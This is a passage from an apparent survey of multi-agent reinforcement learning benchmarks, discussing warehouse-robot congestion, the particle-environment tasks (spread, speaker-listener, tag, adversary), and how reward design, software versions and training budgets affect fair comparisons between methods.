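Their results support the view that learning is slow because rewarded experience is scarce. When each robot learned from every robot's experience, scores began to rise after roughly $1/N$ as many steps as with independent learning, where $N$ is the number of robots. That is about what one would expect if each robot had $N$ times as many deliveries to learn from. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments* reports that the easiest RWARE tasks can still be solved in a couple of hours, and recommends independent actor-critic learning as a simple method that works on them.

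### Map size and the number of requests

Rewards are rarer on larger maps because trips are longer and an agent that lifts a shelf at random is less likely to pick a requested one. With two shelves requested, that chance is one in 16 on the tiny map, one in 40 on the small map and one in 112 on the large map.

Longer trips would lower even a perfect team's score, so a lower return on a bigger map doesn't necessarily mean that the robots learned less. The small map is as wide as the tiny one and a little less than twice as tall. If trips take up to twice as long, a team that drives equally well should make at least half as many deliveries. In the benchmark with four robots, MAPPO kept about 55% of its return, falling from 49.42 on the tiny map to 27.00 on the small one. IA2C fell from 26.34 to 6.54, a loss of three-quarters. Distance alone can't explain a drop that large, so IA2C probably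 also learned less from the rarer rewards.

The other setting is the number of requests, $R$, which by default equals the number of robots, $N$. Adding "easy" to the task's name doubles $R$, and adding "hard" halves it. On the tiny map with two robots, the hard version has one request, the default two and the easy version four.

The number of requests affects trained teams as well as untrained ones. In the hard version there are half as many requested shelves as robots, so at any moment at least half of the team has no requested shelf to carry. Two robots may drive towards the same shelf, and one then wastes the trip. With $2N$ requests this happens less often, and each robot is more likely to find a requested shelf nearby.

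The default also complicates comparisons between teams of different sizes. Going from tiny-2ag to tiny-4ag adds two robots, but it also adds two requests, which makes rewards easier to find. To change only the number of robots, a researcher can compare tiny-4ag with tiny-2ag-easy, since both have four requests, or set the length of the request list directly.

Robots can also make rewards scarcer for each other. Christianos and colleagues rewarded each robot only for its own deliveries and found that independent learners often improved at different rates. A robot that learned early could take most of the requests, leaving slower partners fewer chances to discover how to deliver. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments* justifies summing the robots' returns on the grounds that no agent can benefit at another's expense. This result seems to conflict with that claim,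 at least during training. The sum is still a sensible measure of what the team achieved, but it can hide an uneven split of the work, such as one busy robot and three idle ones.

### Congestion

Sparse rewards would be a problem even for a robot working alone, but congestion needs at least two robots. It mostly appears after they have started to learn, because robots are confined to the aisles when they carry shelves, and before then they rarely lift one.

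An empty robot can avoid almost any obstruction. If it meets another robot in an aisle, it can turn and drive under the nearest shelf in two steps. A loaded robot can't drive under other shelves. On the tiny map, half of the shelves are in the outer columns of their blocks, nearest the walls. These outer shelves have other shelves on their remaining sides, so a robot carrying one normally has to leave by an outer aisle, which is one cell wide.

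Suppose robot A has lifted the shelf in column 2, row 2, and is driving down the left-hand aisle, column 1, towards the goals. Robot B has delivered the shelf from column 2, row 3, and is driving up the same aisle to put it back. They meet with A in row 5 and B in row 6. Each robot needs to move into the cell the other occupies, but they cannot swap places, and standing shelves block the side of the aisle.

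Neither robot could have seen this coming. When A was in row 4 and B in row 6, there was one empty cell between them, and each robot's view ended at that cell. They first see each other when they are already face to face. At that point, A's view contains the following:

- three cells outside the map, beyond the wall;
- three shelves along the right-hand side of the aisle, and whether each is on the request list;
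- the aisle cell behind it and its own cell;
- the cell ahead, which contains a robot facing A and a shelf.

A can infer that B is loaded, since shelves cannot stand in an aisle. It cannot see where B is going, whether a third robot is waiting behind B, or where the two free slots are (rows 2 and 3). B's view is much the same from the other side.

One of them has to back out. B could turn around, drive down to row 11, let A turn off along row 10 towards the goals, then turn around again and return to where it was. This takes at least 14 steps, made up of four turns and ten moves. If another loaded robot has followed B into the aisle, B cannot do this until that robot backs out too.

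Learned policies can easily fail when two robots block each other. If both keep trying to move forward, nothing changes, so they receive the same observations on the next step. Robots that have no memory and always choose the same action for the same observation will stay stuck for the rest of the episode. Robots that choose actions with some randomness will eventually try something else, although both may try to retreat at the same time.

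The reward also matters. If each robot is rewarded only for its own deliveries, B spends 14 steps backing out and gains only the chance to continue its own trip. With a common reward, B also benefits when A delivers, but this introduces a credit assignment problem, which is harder here because the reward arrives several steps after B backs out.

Robots can avoid the meeting if they learn a traffic rule, such as driving down the outer aisles but never up them, and returning shelves by way of the open centre and the top row. Every robot observes its own position and direction, so the rule needs no communication, but it makes trips longer. From the left-hand goal to the slot in row 3, B would cover 16 cells of aisle instead of 12. For a slot in row 9, it would cover 22 instead of 6. With only two robots on the map, an occasional deadlock might waste less time than the detour.

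*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) studies this problem more directly, using warehouse layouts with one-lane aisles to provoke conflicts. The robots have to time their entry into a passage, find a way around each other or retreat. One-lane aisles are also realistic, because they leave more floor space for goods.

### How much congestion matters in the published results

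Papoudakis and colleagues compared IA2C and IPPO with MAA2C and MAPPO, which are the same algorithms with critics that see the whole warehouse. With two robots on the tiny map, MAA2C's best average return was only 2% higher than IA2C's, and MAPPO's was 5% higher than IPPO's. With four robots, the gains were 23% and 55%. They attribute the larger gains to congestion, since four robots need a lot of coordination to avoid getting stuck in narrow passages, while two rarely get stuck.

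The explanation is plausible, but the results on the small map fit it less well. Four robots have nearly twice as much space there, so if congestion were the only cause, the benefit should shrink. It falls from 55% to 37% for MAPPO but grows from 23% to 57% for MAA2C. Scores on tiny-4ag also varied a great deal between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 deliveries either side of the average for both MAA2C and IPPO. A critic that sees the whole warehouse may estimate returns better when rewards are rare, whether or not the robots are in each other's way.

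When a team delivers little, returns alone can't show whether it is stuck in the aisles or never learned to find the right shelves. *Coordination Matters* therefore reports deliveries together with cancelled movements in RWARE, which are attempts to drive forward that the rules blocked. Cancelled movements aren't enough by themselves, because robots that stand still have none.

### What the simulation leaves out

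RWARE does not model the contents of its shelves. In a Kiva warehouse, a customer's order may need several products from different shelves, and the robot may have to rotate a shelf because the product is on a particular side. In RWARE, a delivery is complete as soon as a requested shelf reaches a goal, whichever way the robot is facing.

RWARE also has no human pickers. A Kiva station keeps a small queue of robots so that a new side of a shelf reaches the picker every six seconds, and the picker's speed limits how much the station can handle. A robot in RWARE can leave the goal on the next step, so throughput depends only on how fast the robots work and whether they block each other. A separate version of the simulation, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *task-assignment-robotic-warehouse*, adds pickers who help the vehicles load and unload.

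The physics is equally simple. Robots never need to recharge, and they don't speed up, slow down or drift off course. Turning on the spot, driving one cell and lifting a shelf each take one step, and a loaded robot turns and drives as fast as an empty one. A failed move wastes one step, although in a real warehouse it could mean a crash.

In one respect, though, RWARE is harder than the real job. In Kiva's system, a central job manager decides which robot takes which shelf to which station, and the robot's own software then plans a path. According to MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, conventional planners prevent crashes by keeping one robot on course and replanning the other's path. RWARE robots have no job manager or planner, so they have to find the requested shelves, divide them up and avoid each other using only what they can see in nine cells. A method that fails in RWARE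 might therefore do much better in a warehouse where the robots are told the location of their next shelf.

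## The particle environments: covering targets, sending messages and tagging

Robots in RWARE can go hundreds of steps without a reward. Most MPE tasks give a reward at every step, and an episode lasts only 25 steps. These tasks are difficult because an agent's best move depends on what its partners are doing, or on something only a partner knows.

Agents in MPE are small discs that slide around a flat area. The area also contains fixed circles called landmarks, which are targets in some tasks and obstacles in others.

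### An experiment on language

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018) describes the original version, which first circulated in 2017. The paper tests whether agents will invent a language if they need one. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a particular landmark. At every step, it could send one of 20 symbols, which initially had no meaning.

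The agents came to use separate symbols for landmark colours, for actions and for each other. They typically sent the symbol for "go" first, so that the listener could set off before it knew the destination. When Mordatch and Abbeel switched off the symbols but let agents see each other, some agents pointed with their gaze or led the way. When a partner could neither see nor hear, agents pushed it to the target. With no communication of any kind, every agent headed for the middle of the landmarks, and the average test reward was −0.920, compared with −0.392 for agents that could use symbols.

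These agents had a lot of help in training. Mordatch and Abbeel made the whole simulation differentiable, so they could calculate how a small change in a message would affect later rewards. They also rewarded agents for correctly predicting each other's goals. A reinforcement learner has neither advantage and must learn by trial and error which messages are useful.

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) tried a harder version in which agents had different roles, some tasks were competitive and all the agents were trained by reinforcement learning. Their code became OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), which has nine tasks, including a single-agent task meant only for debugging. OpenAI no longer updates it, but the Farama Foundation, which looks after open-source reinforcement learning software, maintains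 a successor called MPE2.

Papoudakis and colleagues used four of the tasks in their benchmark. The names vary between papers and code.

| Task | Name in the code | Name in the 2017 paper | Learning agents in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | simple_spread | Cooperative navigation | 3 |
| Speaker-listener | simple_speaker_listener | Cooperative communication | 2 |
| Tag | simple_tag | Predator-prey | 3 |
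| Adversary | simple_adversary | Physical deception | 2 |

### How agents move and talk

At the start of an episode, the software places agents and landmarks at random in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. According to the Farama Foundation's *MPE*, the documentation for the current version, they are typically one to two units apart. By default, an agent that can move has five actions: push left, right, up or down, or do nothing. In OpenAI's code, a push of strength $F$ changes the agent's velocity $v$ and then its position $p$ as follows:

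$$v \leftarrow 0.75\,v + 0.1\,F, \qquad p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,v.$$

An agent loses a quarter of its speed at every step, so a constant force $F$ brings it to a steady speed of $0.4F$ unless the task sets a lower limit. If it stops pushing when its speed is $v$, it slides another $0.3v$. At speed 1 that is 0.3 units, the full width of an agent in spread, so agents have to learn to brake before they arrive.

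An agent that can send messages broadcasts one symbol from a set of two to ten, depending on the task, and its partners observe the symbol on the next step. Sending a message does not reduce the reward.

Agents observe positions relative to their own. Mordatch and Abbeel also rotated each agent's view by a random private angle, so that no symbol could come to mean "the leftmost landmark". The released tasks leave out this rotation, so left is the same direction for every agent. This makes some tasks easier, because agents can use fixed rules about left and right.

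### Spread: choosing different landmarks

In spread, $N$ agents have to cover $N$ landmarks without bumping into each other. The usual number is three. If $p_i$ is the position of agent $i$ and $q_l$ the position of landmark $l$, the team's reward at each step is

$$R = -\sum_{l=1}^{N} \min_{i} \lVert p_i - q_l \rVert - C,$$

where $C$ is the penalty for collisions. Each landmark costs the team its distance to the nearest agent, so the reward is zero when every landmark has an agent on it and nobody is touching.

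According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, two agents collide when their centres are less than 0.3 apart, and each loses 1 point for every other agent it touches. By default, an agent's reward is half the shared distance term plus half its own collision penalty. Agents therefore don't quite share a common reward, and a researcher who wants one has to combine their rewards.

Suppose the landmarks are in a row at (−0.8, 0), (0, 0) and (0.8, 0). Agent A starts at (−0.4, 0.3), B at (0.4, 0.3) and C at (0, 0.6).

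| Situation | Sum of nearest distances | Reward with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | −0.75 each |
| A and B collide, each 0.1 from the middle landmark | 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.5 | −1.25 for A and B, −0.75 for C |
| A on the left landmark, B on the right, C still at its start | 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | −0.30 each |
| Every landmark covered | 0 | 0 each |

A and B are each as close to the middle landmark as to an outer one. If both choose the middle, the team is no nearer to covering the landmarks than at the start, and both agents are penalized for colliding. At the start, C is not the nearest agent to any landmark, so small movements by C don't change the distance term. C can therefore learn very little from the reward, even though it arrives at every step.

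Three agents can divide three landmarks among themselves in $3! = 6$ ways, and all six earn the same reward once everyone has arrived. They differ only in how far the agents travel. Sending A left, B right and C to the middle takes 1.6 units of travel in total, and the longest of the six takes about 3.1. With $N$ agents and $N$ landmarks there are $N!$ assignments, which is 720 for six agents and more than 3.6 million for ten. The agents need to settle on the same assignment. If each agent picked a landmark at random, they would all pick different ones with probability $N!/N^N$, which is 22% for three agents, 1.5% for six and 0.04% for ten.

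The choice is easier than it seems from those numbers. Each agent sees the positions of all the landmarks and all the other agents, so three agents could each work out the shortest assignment and reach the same answer, unless there is a tie. They could also follow a cruder rule in which A always takes the leftmost landmark, B the next and C the rightmost. In the example, this rule results in 2.0 units of travel instead of 1.6, but no agent has to look at the others. The Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* page for MPE2 also states that agents can generally solve the task when they see only their nearest neighbours, by covering nearby landmarks.

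Spread scores are hard to interpret on their own. Under the formula above, a team that never moved would lose about 48 points per episode for distance. Papoudakis and colleagues report −126.62 for their best method, so their figure must include several copies of the distance term or some other fixed penalty. Researchers can make results clearer by also reporting how many landmarks the team covered and how often agents collided. The spread code has a diagnostic function that measures both, counting a landmark as covered when an agent is within 0.1 of it. The PettingZoo version, though, also counts each agent as colliding with itself, which adds one false collision per agent at every step.

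### Speaker-listener: the ignored message

Speaker-listener has two agents and three landmarks of different colours. The speaker cannot move. It observes only the colour of the target landmark, as three numbers, and sends one of three symbols. The listener can move but doesn't know which landmark is the target. It observes 11 numbers, which give its velocity, the relative positions of the landmarks and the latest symbol. In the Farama Foundation's code for *Simple Speaker Listener*, both agents receive a reward equal to minus the squared distance between the listener and the target.

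The task has a simple solution in which the speaker uses a different symbol for each colour and the listener goes to the colour that the symbol stands for. Any of the six ways of matching symbols to colours works, as long as both agents use the same one.

Many learning methods instead end up with a listener that ignores the speaker and stands in the middle of the landmarks. Suppose that the symbols carry no information. If the landmarks are at $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, with their average position at $\bar g$, a listener at $x$ has an expected squared distance to the target of

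$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\lVert x - g_k\rVert^2 = \lVert x-\bar g\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\lVert g_k-\bar g\rVert^2 .$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the listener, and it is zero at $\bar g$. With landmarks at (−0.6, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.9), a listener that stands at their average position loses 0.42 points per step. One that guesses by going to a landmark at random loses 0.84 on average, twice as much.

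At the beginning of training, the symbols carry no information because the speaker picks them at random. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) explains that the listener can't improve by paying attention to random symbols, and the speaker can't improve by choosing better ones while the listener behaves the same way whatever it hears. The listener can, however, get a higher reward straight away by moving to the middle. Once it has learned to do that, neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, which is the same kind of trap as both agents choosing B in the climbing game.

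Lowe and colleagues compared their method, MADDPG, on this task with DDPG, which it extends, and with four other single-agent methods. In those five methods, each agent learned separately. After 25,000 episodes, they measured how often the listener reached the target and its average distance from the target.

| Method | Average distance from target | Episodes in which the listener reached it |
|---|---|---|
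| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.333 | 13.6% |

With DDPG, the speaker repeated the same symbol and the listener moved to the middle. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the agents lacked a consistent learning signal. The speaker gets a bad reward even for the right symbol if the listener goes the wrong way. MADDPG's critic receives both agents' observations and actions, so it can learn that the symbol was good and the movement was bad.

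The bottom three methods, actor-critic, TRPO and REINFORCE, probably failed in part because their listeners had not learned to stay near the landmarks. Two random points in the starting square are about 1.04 apart on average, so a listener that never moved would have done better than all three. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about communication.

Lowe and colleagues also found easier versions that ordinary policy gradient methods could learn. In one, the listener only had to name, in a single step, what the speaker saw. In another, the agents and landmarks always started in the same evenly spaced positions. The full task is harder because the agents have to agree on a code while the listener is still learning to navigate.

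Rewards alone may not show whether a listener is using the messages it receives. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a speaker's messages depend on what it observes or intends to do, from positive listening, where a message changes how the listener behaves. A researcher can check for positive listening by replacing the message with zeros and seeing whether the listener's path changes. If it never does, the listener is ignoring the speaker, though the speaker's messages may still meet the condition for positive signalling.

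Even a successful pair has learned only a fixed label for each target, so the speaker can repeat one symbol for the whole episode without watching the listener. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) makes the task harder by using six landmarks but only five symbols. The speaker, which can now see where the listener is, has to give directions instead and update them as the listener moves. In the hardest variant, the listener can't see the landmarks and must also avoid obstacles.

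### Tag: cornering a faster opponent

In tag, three predators chase one prey around two large obstacles. The code calls the predators "adversaries" and the prey a "good agent". Predators have a top speed of 1.0 and the prey 1.3, so a predator covers at most 0.1 units per step and the prey 0.13. A predator that starts one unit behind and chases in a straight line will be 1.75 units behind after 25 steps. The predators therefore need to approach from different sides or trap the prey against an obstacle.

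The Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* defines a touch as a distance of less than 0.125 between the centres of a predator and the prey. At each step, every predator receives 10 points for each predator touching the prey, so if two touch it at once, all three receive 20. The prey loses 10 points for each touch.

The area has no walls. A penalty discourages the prey from leaving, but it starts small. At 0.5 units beyond the edge, the prey loses about 2.7 points per step, far less than it loses when touched, so a prey that is being chased may do better to leave.

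Predators in tag receive no reward until one of them touches the prey, unless the code's option to also reward them for getting closer is turned on. That option is off by default, so tag's rewards aren't really dense, although Papoudakis and colleagues describe MPE rewards that way.

Tag was originally a competitive game in which both the predators and the prey learned. Lowe and colleagues trained both sides with MADDPG and with DDPG, then played them against each other. They counted how many times per episode the predators touched the prey, both when the prey was 30% faster than the predators and when it was twice as fast.

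| Prey | Predators | Touches, prey 30% faster | Touches, prey twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | MADDPG | 16.1 | 0.405 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 0.321 |
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 0.202 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 10.3 | 0.298 |

Lowe and colleagues emphasise the difference between 16.1 and 10.3 touches, but that comparison changes both the predators and the prey. Against DDPG prey, MADDPG predators made 16.1 touches and DDPG predators made 9.4. Against MADDPG prey, the counts were much closer, at 11.0 and 10.3. When the MADDPG prey was twice as fast, the DDPG predators did better. Touches were rare in that version, and each method was run only three times, so the reversal may be due to chance.

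The table also shows why a cooperative benchmark can't let each method train its own prey. MADDPG scores 11.0 against its own prey and DDPG scores 9.4 against its own, so MADDPG's predators look only slightly better, partly because their prey is more elusive. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore gave every method the same opponent. They trained all four agents with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes, then fixed the prey's policy and restarted the three predators from scratch.

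Fixing the prey's behaviour makes tag a purely cooperative task and lets researchers compare predators directly. It also makes the task easier in one respect, since only the teammates' behaviour keeps changing. The predators can learn the habits of one prey, so their score may not carry over to another.

Lowe and colleagues found some evidence that prey are easier to exploit when they behave in only one way. They trained some prey with two policies each, choosing one at random for each episode. Ordinary predators touched these prey 0.125 times per episode on average, compared with 0.201 times for prey with a single policy.

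Other researchers script the prey instead of training it. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repulsion forces push the prey away, so only the predators learn. A scripted prey is easier to reproduce than one controlled by a saved neural network, but just as predictable.

The current software also has an optional training curriculum, described in the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, in which the prey moves at half speed, then three-quarters speed and finally full speed. At half speed the prey is slower than the predators, so one predator could catch it by simple pursuit, and a score from that stage is weak evidence of teamwork.

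### Adversary: hiding the goal

In adversary, two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the goal, and an opponent does not. The opponent sees the landmarks and the agents, so it can try to work out the goal from where they go. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_adversary.simple_adversary*, the cooperating agents each receive

$$r = d_{\text{opponent}} - \min_i d_i,$$

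where $d_{\text{opponent}}$ is the opponent's distance from the goal and $d_i$ is agent $i$'s distance. Only one agent has to reach the goal, which leaves the other free to act as a decoy.

Suppose that the landmarks are one unit apart.

| What the agents do | What the opponent does | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to the goal | Follows them | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Both go to the other landmark | Follows them | 1 − 1 = 0 |
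| One goes to each landmark | Picks a landmark at random | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 on average |
| One goes to each landmark | Goes to the wrong landmark | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The agents should split up and cover both landmarks. If they do this in the same way whichever landmark is the goal, the opponent can't infer the goal from their positions. The agent at the wrong landmark helps by making the opponent less certain. This is hard to learn because the agent's contribution depends on the other agent already being at the goal and on how the opponent responds.

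Lowe and colleagues again trained both sides with each method. They counted a success whenever an agent or the opponent came within a small distance of the goal.

| Agents | Opponent | Two landmarks: agents / opponent | Four landmarks: agents / opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% / 39.2% | 81.5% / 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% / 16.4% | 69.6% / 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% / 59.0% | 35.7% / 32.1% |
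| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% / 38.6% | 18.4% / 35.8% |

(With four landmarks there are also four cooperating agents.)

MADDPG agents clearly did better against either opponent. When DDPG agents failed, typically one went straight to the goal and the opponent followed it, while the other wandered off. The opponent's success rate is harder to interpret. An opponent that went to one of the two landmarks at random would succeed 50% of the time, yet the DDPG opponent reached the goal in only 16.4% of episodes against MADDPG agents. Good deception alone should not reduce the success rate that far below chance. The opponent may have been actively misled, or it may have stopped somewhere between the landmarks and reached neither.

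As in tag, Papoudakis and colleagues use a fixed opponent, trained with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes. Agents can learn to steer this opponent towards the wrong landmark and earn more than 0.5 per step in the example. An opponent that kept learning would eventually stop being misled. A high score against a fixed opponent may therefore come from exploiting its mistakes rather than from concealing the goal.

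### MADDPG after 2017

Lowe and colleagues' results strongly supported centralised critics, and MADDPG became a standard method to compare against. Some later baselines outperformed it even on these tasks. In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, MADDPG scored −13.56 on speaker-listener, slightly worse than two kinds of independent learner, IA2C (−12.60) and IPPO (−13.10). IA2C also averaged higher than MADDPG on the other three tasks.

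Independent actor-critic learning reached the target only 17.2% of the time in 2017 but did better in later tests by Papoudakis and colleagues. They trained on-policy methods for 20 million steps, or 800,000 episodes, 32 times as many as Lowe and colleagues used. They also tuned every method on speaker-listener itself and used more modern implementations. Some of the weakness that Lowe and colleagues found in independent learning was probably due to short training and poorly performing baselines.

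MADDPG had only two million training steps in the later benchmark, but that doesn't fully explain why other methods beat it, because QMIX had the same number and did better on all four tasks. IQL, an independent method also trained for two million steps, beat MADDPG on three. The exception was speaker-listener, where IQL averaged −18.36. Papoudakis and colleagues mention a suboptimal solution to this task at around −17. They do not describe the behaviour behind it, but a listener that ignores messages is an obvious candidate. The 2017 diagnosis may therefore still hold for independent agents that learn from stored experience, even though MADDPG is no longer the best remedy.

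### How much can small tasks with frequent rewards show?

Success on tasks with so few learning agents and such frequent feedback may not be good evidence that a method can coordinate a team.

The doubt is best justified for spread, where eight of the nine methods in the benchmark scored between −126.62 and −141.70 and only COMA fell well behind. As in LBF, agents can do well by following a fixed rule, without responding to each other. In Lowe and colleagues' results, MADDPG's advantage over DDPG was also much smaller in spread than in speaker-listener. With three agents, MADDPG's average distance was 1.767 and DDPG's was 1.858, although MADDPG had 44% fewer collisions. With six agents, the distances were almost identical at 3.345 and 3.350.

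Researchers also disagree about how much information the agents lack. Papoudakis and colleagues classify every task except speaker-listener as fully observable. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), which evaluates a new method on six MPE tasks, calls the environments partially observable because no agent receives the full state directly. In the code for spread, each agent observes every position but not its partners' velocities. An agent with memory could estimate the velocities from two successive observations, so the task is a poor test of acting on limited information.

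Frequent rewards do not make every task easy, however. In speaker-listener, they help create the trap in which the listener settles in the middle of the landmarks. It earns a better reward there than by guessing, so it learns to go there before it has any reason to pay attention to the speaker. Rewarding the agents only when the listener reached the target would remove the trap, since the middle would usually earn nothing, but the agents would then have to find the target by chance before they could learn anything. Because of this trap, speaker-listener remains a useful test of whether a method can establish communication, even with two agents and a reward at every step.

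Recent variants address the objections separately. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the rewards in spread sparse, which it describes as far more challenging than the usual version. It also adds two tasks in which the agents are physically tied together, so they can earn some reward by acting selfishly but must cooperate closely to get the best scores. Papadopoulos and colleagues keep the standard reward but use more agents and fewer training steps than the earlier benchmark.

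*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) modifies spread so that eight agents start in two groups at opposite ends of the area and have to change places through a corridor that lets at most two pass at a time. Each agent is rewarded for progress towards its own goal and loses 1.5 points for a collision, and the team earns a bonus only when all eight have arrived. This is a much harder test of timing and deadlock avoidance than ordinary spread, but each agent's destination is fixed in advance, so the agents no longer have to decide who goes where.

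## Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two learning methods keeps nearly everything else the same. Before training, an experimenter has to choose the software, the reward, the amount of training and the way of scoring the results, and each choice can favour one method over another.

### Choosing the software

In the original Python packages for LBF and RWARE, every task name ends with a version number. Papoudakis and colleagues list names ending in "-v1", such as rware-tiny-2ag-v1, while the examples in the documentation for release 2.0.0, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, use "-v2". The developers raise the number when they change the software or fix a bug, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

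The Farama Foundation first maintained MPE inside PettingZoo, a library that gives many multi-agent environments the same programming interface, and later moved it to a separate package, MPE2. The foundation's changes to OpenAI's code alter the rewards and observations of some tasks, though it describes them as minor fixes. The default actions also differ, because an agent in OpenAI's version chooses how hard to push in each direction, while an agent in the newer version picks a direction from a list.

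Some researchers also keep their own versions of the environments. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) checked five papers in which agents learn from recorded episodes instead of by acting. One came with its own MPE code, which differed from PettingZoo's, so datasets from different papers seemed to share an environment when they did not.

The newest option is a rewrite in JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor. *JaxMARL* (2023) measured the original spread task at 83,000 steps per second. A single JAX copy ran at only 5,500, but 10,000 copies together reached 40 million. The paper also reports completing 1,024 QMIX training runs on MPE in 198 seconds, while one run with PyMARL, an older training library, took 70 minutes.

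Reimplementing an environment to make it faster can also change the task. Jumanji, InstaDeep's collection of JAX environments, includes level-based foraging and the robotic warehouse, but its versions differ from the originals in several ways.

| | Original package | Jumanji |
|---|---|---|
| RWARE: two robots try to enter one cell | One moves, the other waits | The episode ends |
| RWARE: reward | One per robot | One total, shared by all |
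| RWARE: requests with four robots, by default | 4 | 8 |
| LBF: cooperative-only food | Optional | On by default |
| LBF: default step limit | 50 | 100 in the code, 200 in the description |

The collision rule matters most. Suppose two robots in a team try to enter the same cell about once every 100 steps. In the original warehouse, one of them loses a step. Under the rule that InstaDeep documents for Jumanji, a collision ends the episode, so the same team would complete all 500 steps in only 0.7% of episodes, and its average episode would last about 100 steps. The team would have about a fifth of the time to make deliveries, so its score would depend mostly on avoiding collisions. Jumanji also gives each robot a list of its legal actions, and a method that uses the list has less to learn.

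The original packages are better for comparing a new method with published scores. A rewrite is better when the experimenter plans to rerun every baseline anyway, because it makes many more runs practical.

### Individual or common reward

LBF and RWARE return one reward per agent, and the experimenter decides whether to give each agent its own reward or give every agent the sum. In RWARE, using the sum makes credit assignment harder.

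Suppose $N$ robots deliver shelves independently, and the number each delivers in an episode has variance $\sigma^2$. If one robot improves and delivers $d$ more shelves on average, its own reward and the team's both rise by $d$, but the team's reward has variance $N\sigma^2$. The number of episodes needed to detect the improvement is proportional to the variance divided by $d^2$, so a robot that learns from the common reward needs about $N$ times as many episodes as one that learns from its own. A good critic can predict and remove some of this variation.

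A common reward gives a robot a reason to clear an aisle for its partner. Individual rewards make learning easier by changing what the agents are trying to achieve. Papoudakis and colleagues used common rewards throughout, but they mention a non-cooperative setting as one possible way to deal with RWARE's sparse rewards.

QMIX and VDN need a common reward, but independent learners can use either common or individual rewards. Comparing QMIX with independent learners trained on individual rewards therefore measures the difference in rewards as well as the difference in methods. Training the independent learners with each kind of reward separates the two effects.

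Some researchers give agents the average reward instead of the sum. This doesn't change the best policy, but it may change how the agents learn. Actor-critic methods usually add a small bonus for keeping action choices varied. With four agents, averaging divides every reward by four, which makes the bonus four times as large relative to the rewards. Standardising the rewards, or rescaling them to a fixed average and spread, removes this difference. In the tuned RWARE settings of Papoudakis and colleagues, IA2C and MAA2C standardise rewards but IPPO and MAPPO do not, so the choice between sum and average could affect IPPO and MAPPO. The appendix to *Coordination Matters* records how its experiments combined the rewards, which is good practice.

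Another error is adding up the agents' returns when they share a common reward. If four robots make ten deliveries and each robot receives a reward of 1 for every delivery, each has a return of 10, but the summed return is 40.

### Episode limits

Episodes last 500 steps in RWARE and 25 in MPE. In LBF the limit varies. Experimenters using EPyMARL, the training software Papoudakis and colleagues released with their benchmark, set the LBF limit when they start a run.

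Crossing a 15x15 grid from one corner to the opposite one takes 28 moves, so an agent that starts in the wrong corner can't reach its partner within the 25-step limit that Christianos and colleagues used. With 50 steps it can, and with 200 even a wasteful search may succeed. Raising the limit therefore shifts the test from how efficiently the agents move to whether they can finish the task at all. In RWARE, doubling the limit roughly doubles the return of a team that keeps working, so deliveries per 100 steps are a clearer measure when limits differ.

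### How many steps each method gets

Papoudakis and colleagues trained on-policy methods for ten times as many steps as off-policy ones. In LBF and MPE, on-policy methods trained for 20 million steps and off-policy methods for two million. In RWARE and SMAC, the budgets were 40 million and four million, respectively. They argue that off-policy methods learn more from each step because they reuse it. With a fast simulator, the extra steps don't make on-policy training much slower.

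The argument against giving off-policy methods fewer environment steps is that exploration depends on new steps, not reused ones. In RWARE, off-policy methods had 8,000 episodes to find a first delivery, compared with 80,000 for on-policy methods. If an off-policy method fails, the smaller budget may be the reason.

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained every method for the same number of steps, ten million in LBF and MPE and 40 million in RWARE. This is the right comparison when experience is the main constraint, as it would be with real robots. But it gives off-policy methods much more computing time. Training QMIX took an average of 46 hours in RWARE, compared with nine for MAA2C and 12 for MAPPO. In LBF, QMIX took eight hours, MAA2C one and MAPPO two.

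By those figures, equal computing time would mean roughly four to eight times as many steps for the on-policy methods. The tenfold rule is somewhat generous to them, and equal steps are more generous to off-policy methods. Even so, QMIX still delivered almost nothing in RWARE after 40 million steps, so a short budget was not its only problem there. (These were the "hard" versions of the tasks.)

Comparing methods at a single stopping point can also mislead. Formanek and colleagues trained two methods on recorded StarCraft battles. One was ahead after 25,000 updates and the other after 50,000. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that the length of training should depend on the question and on whether the learning curves have levelled off. Publishing the whole curve, plotted against both steps and computing time, lets readers compare the methods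 at whichever training budget they care about.

### Tuning

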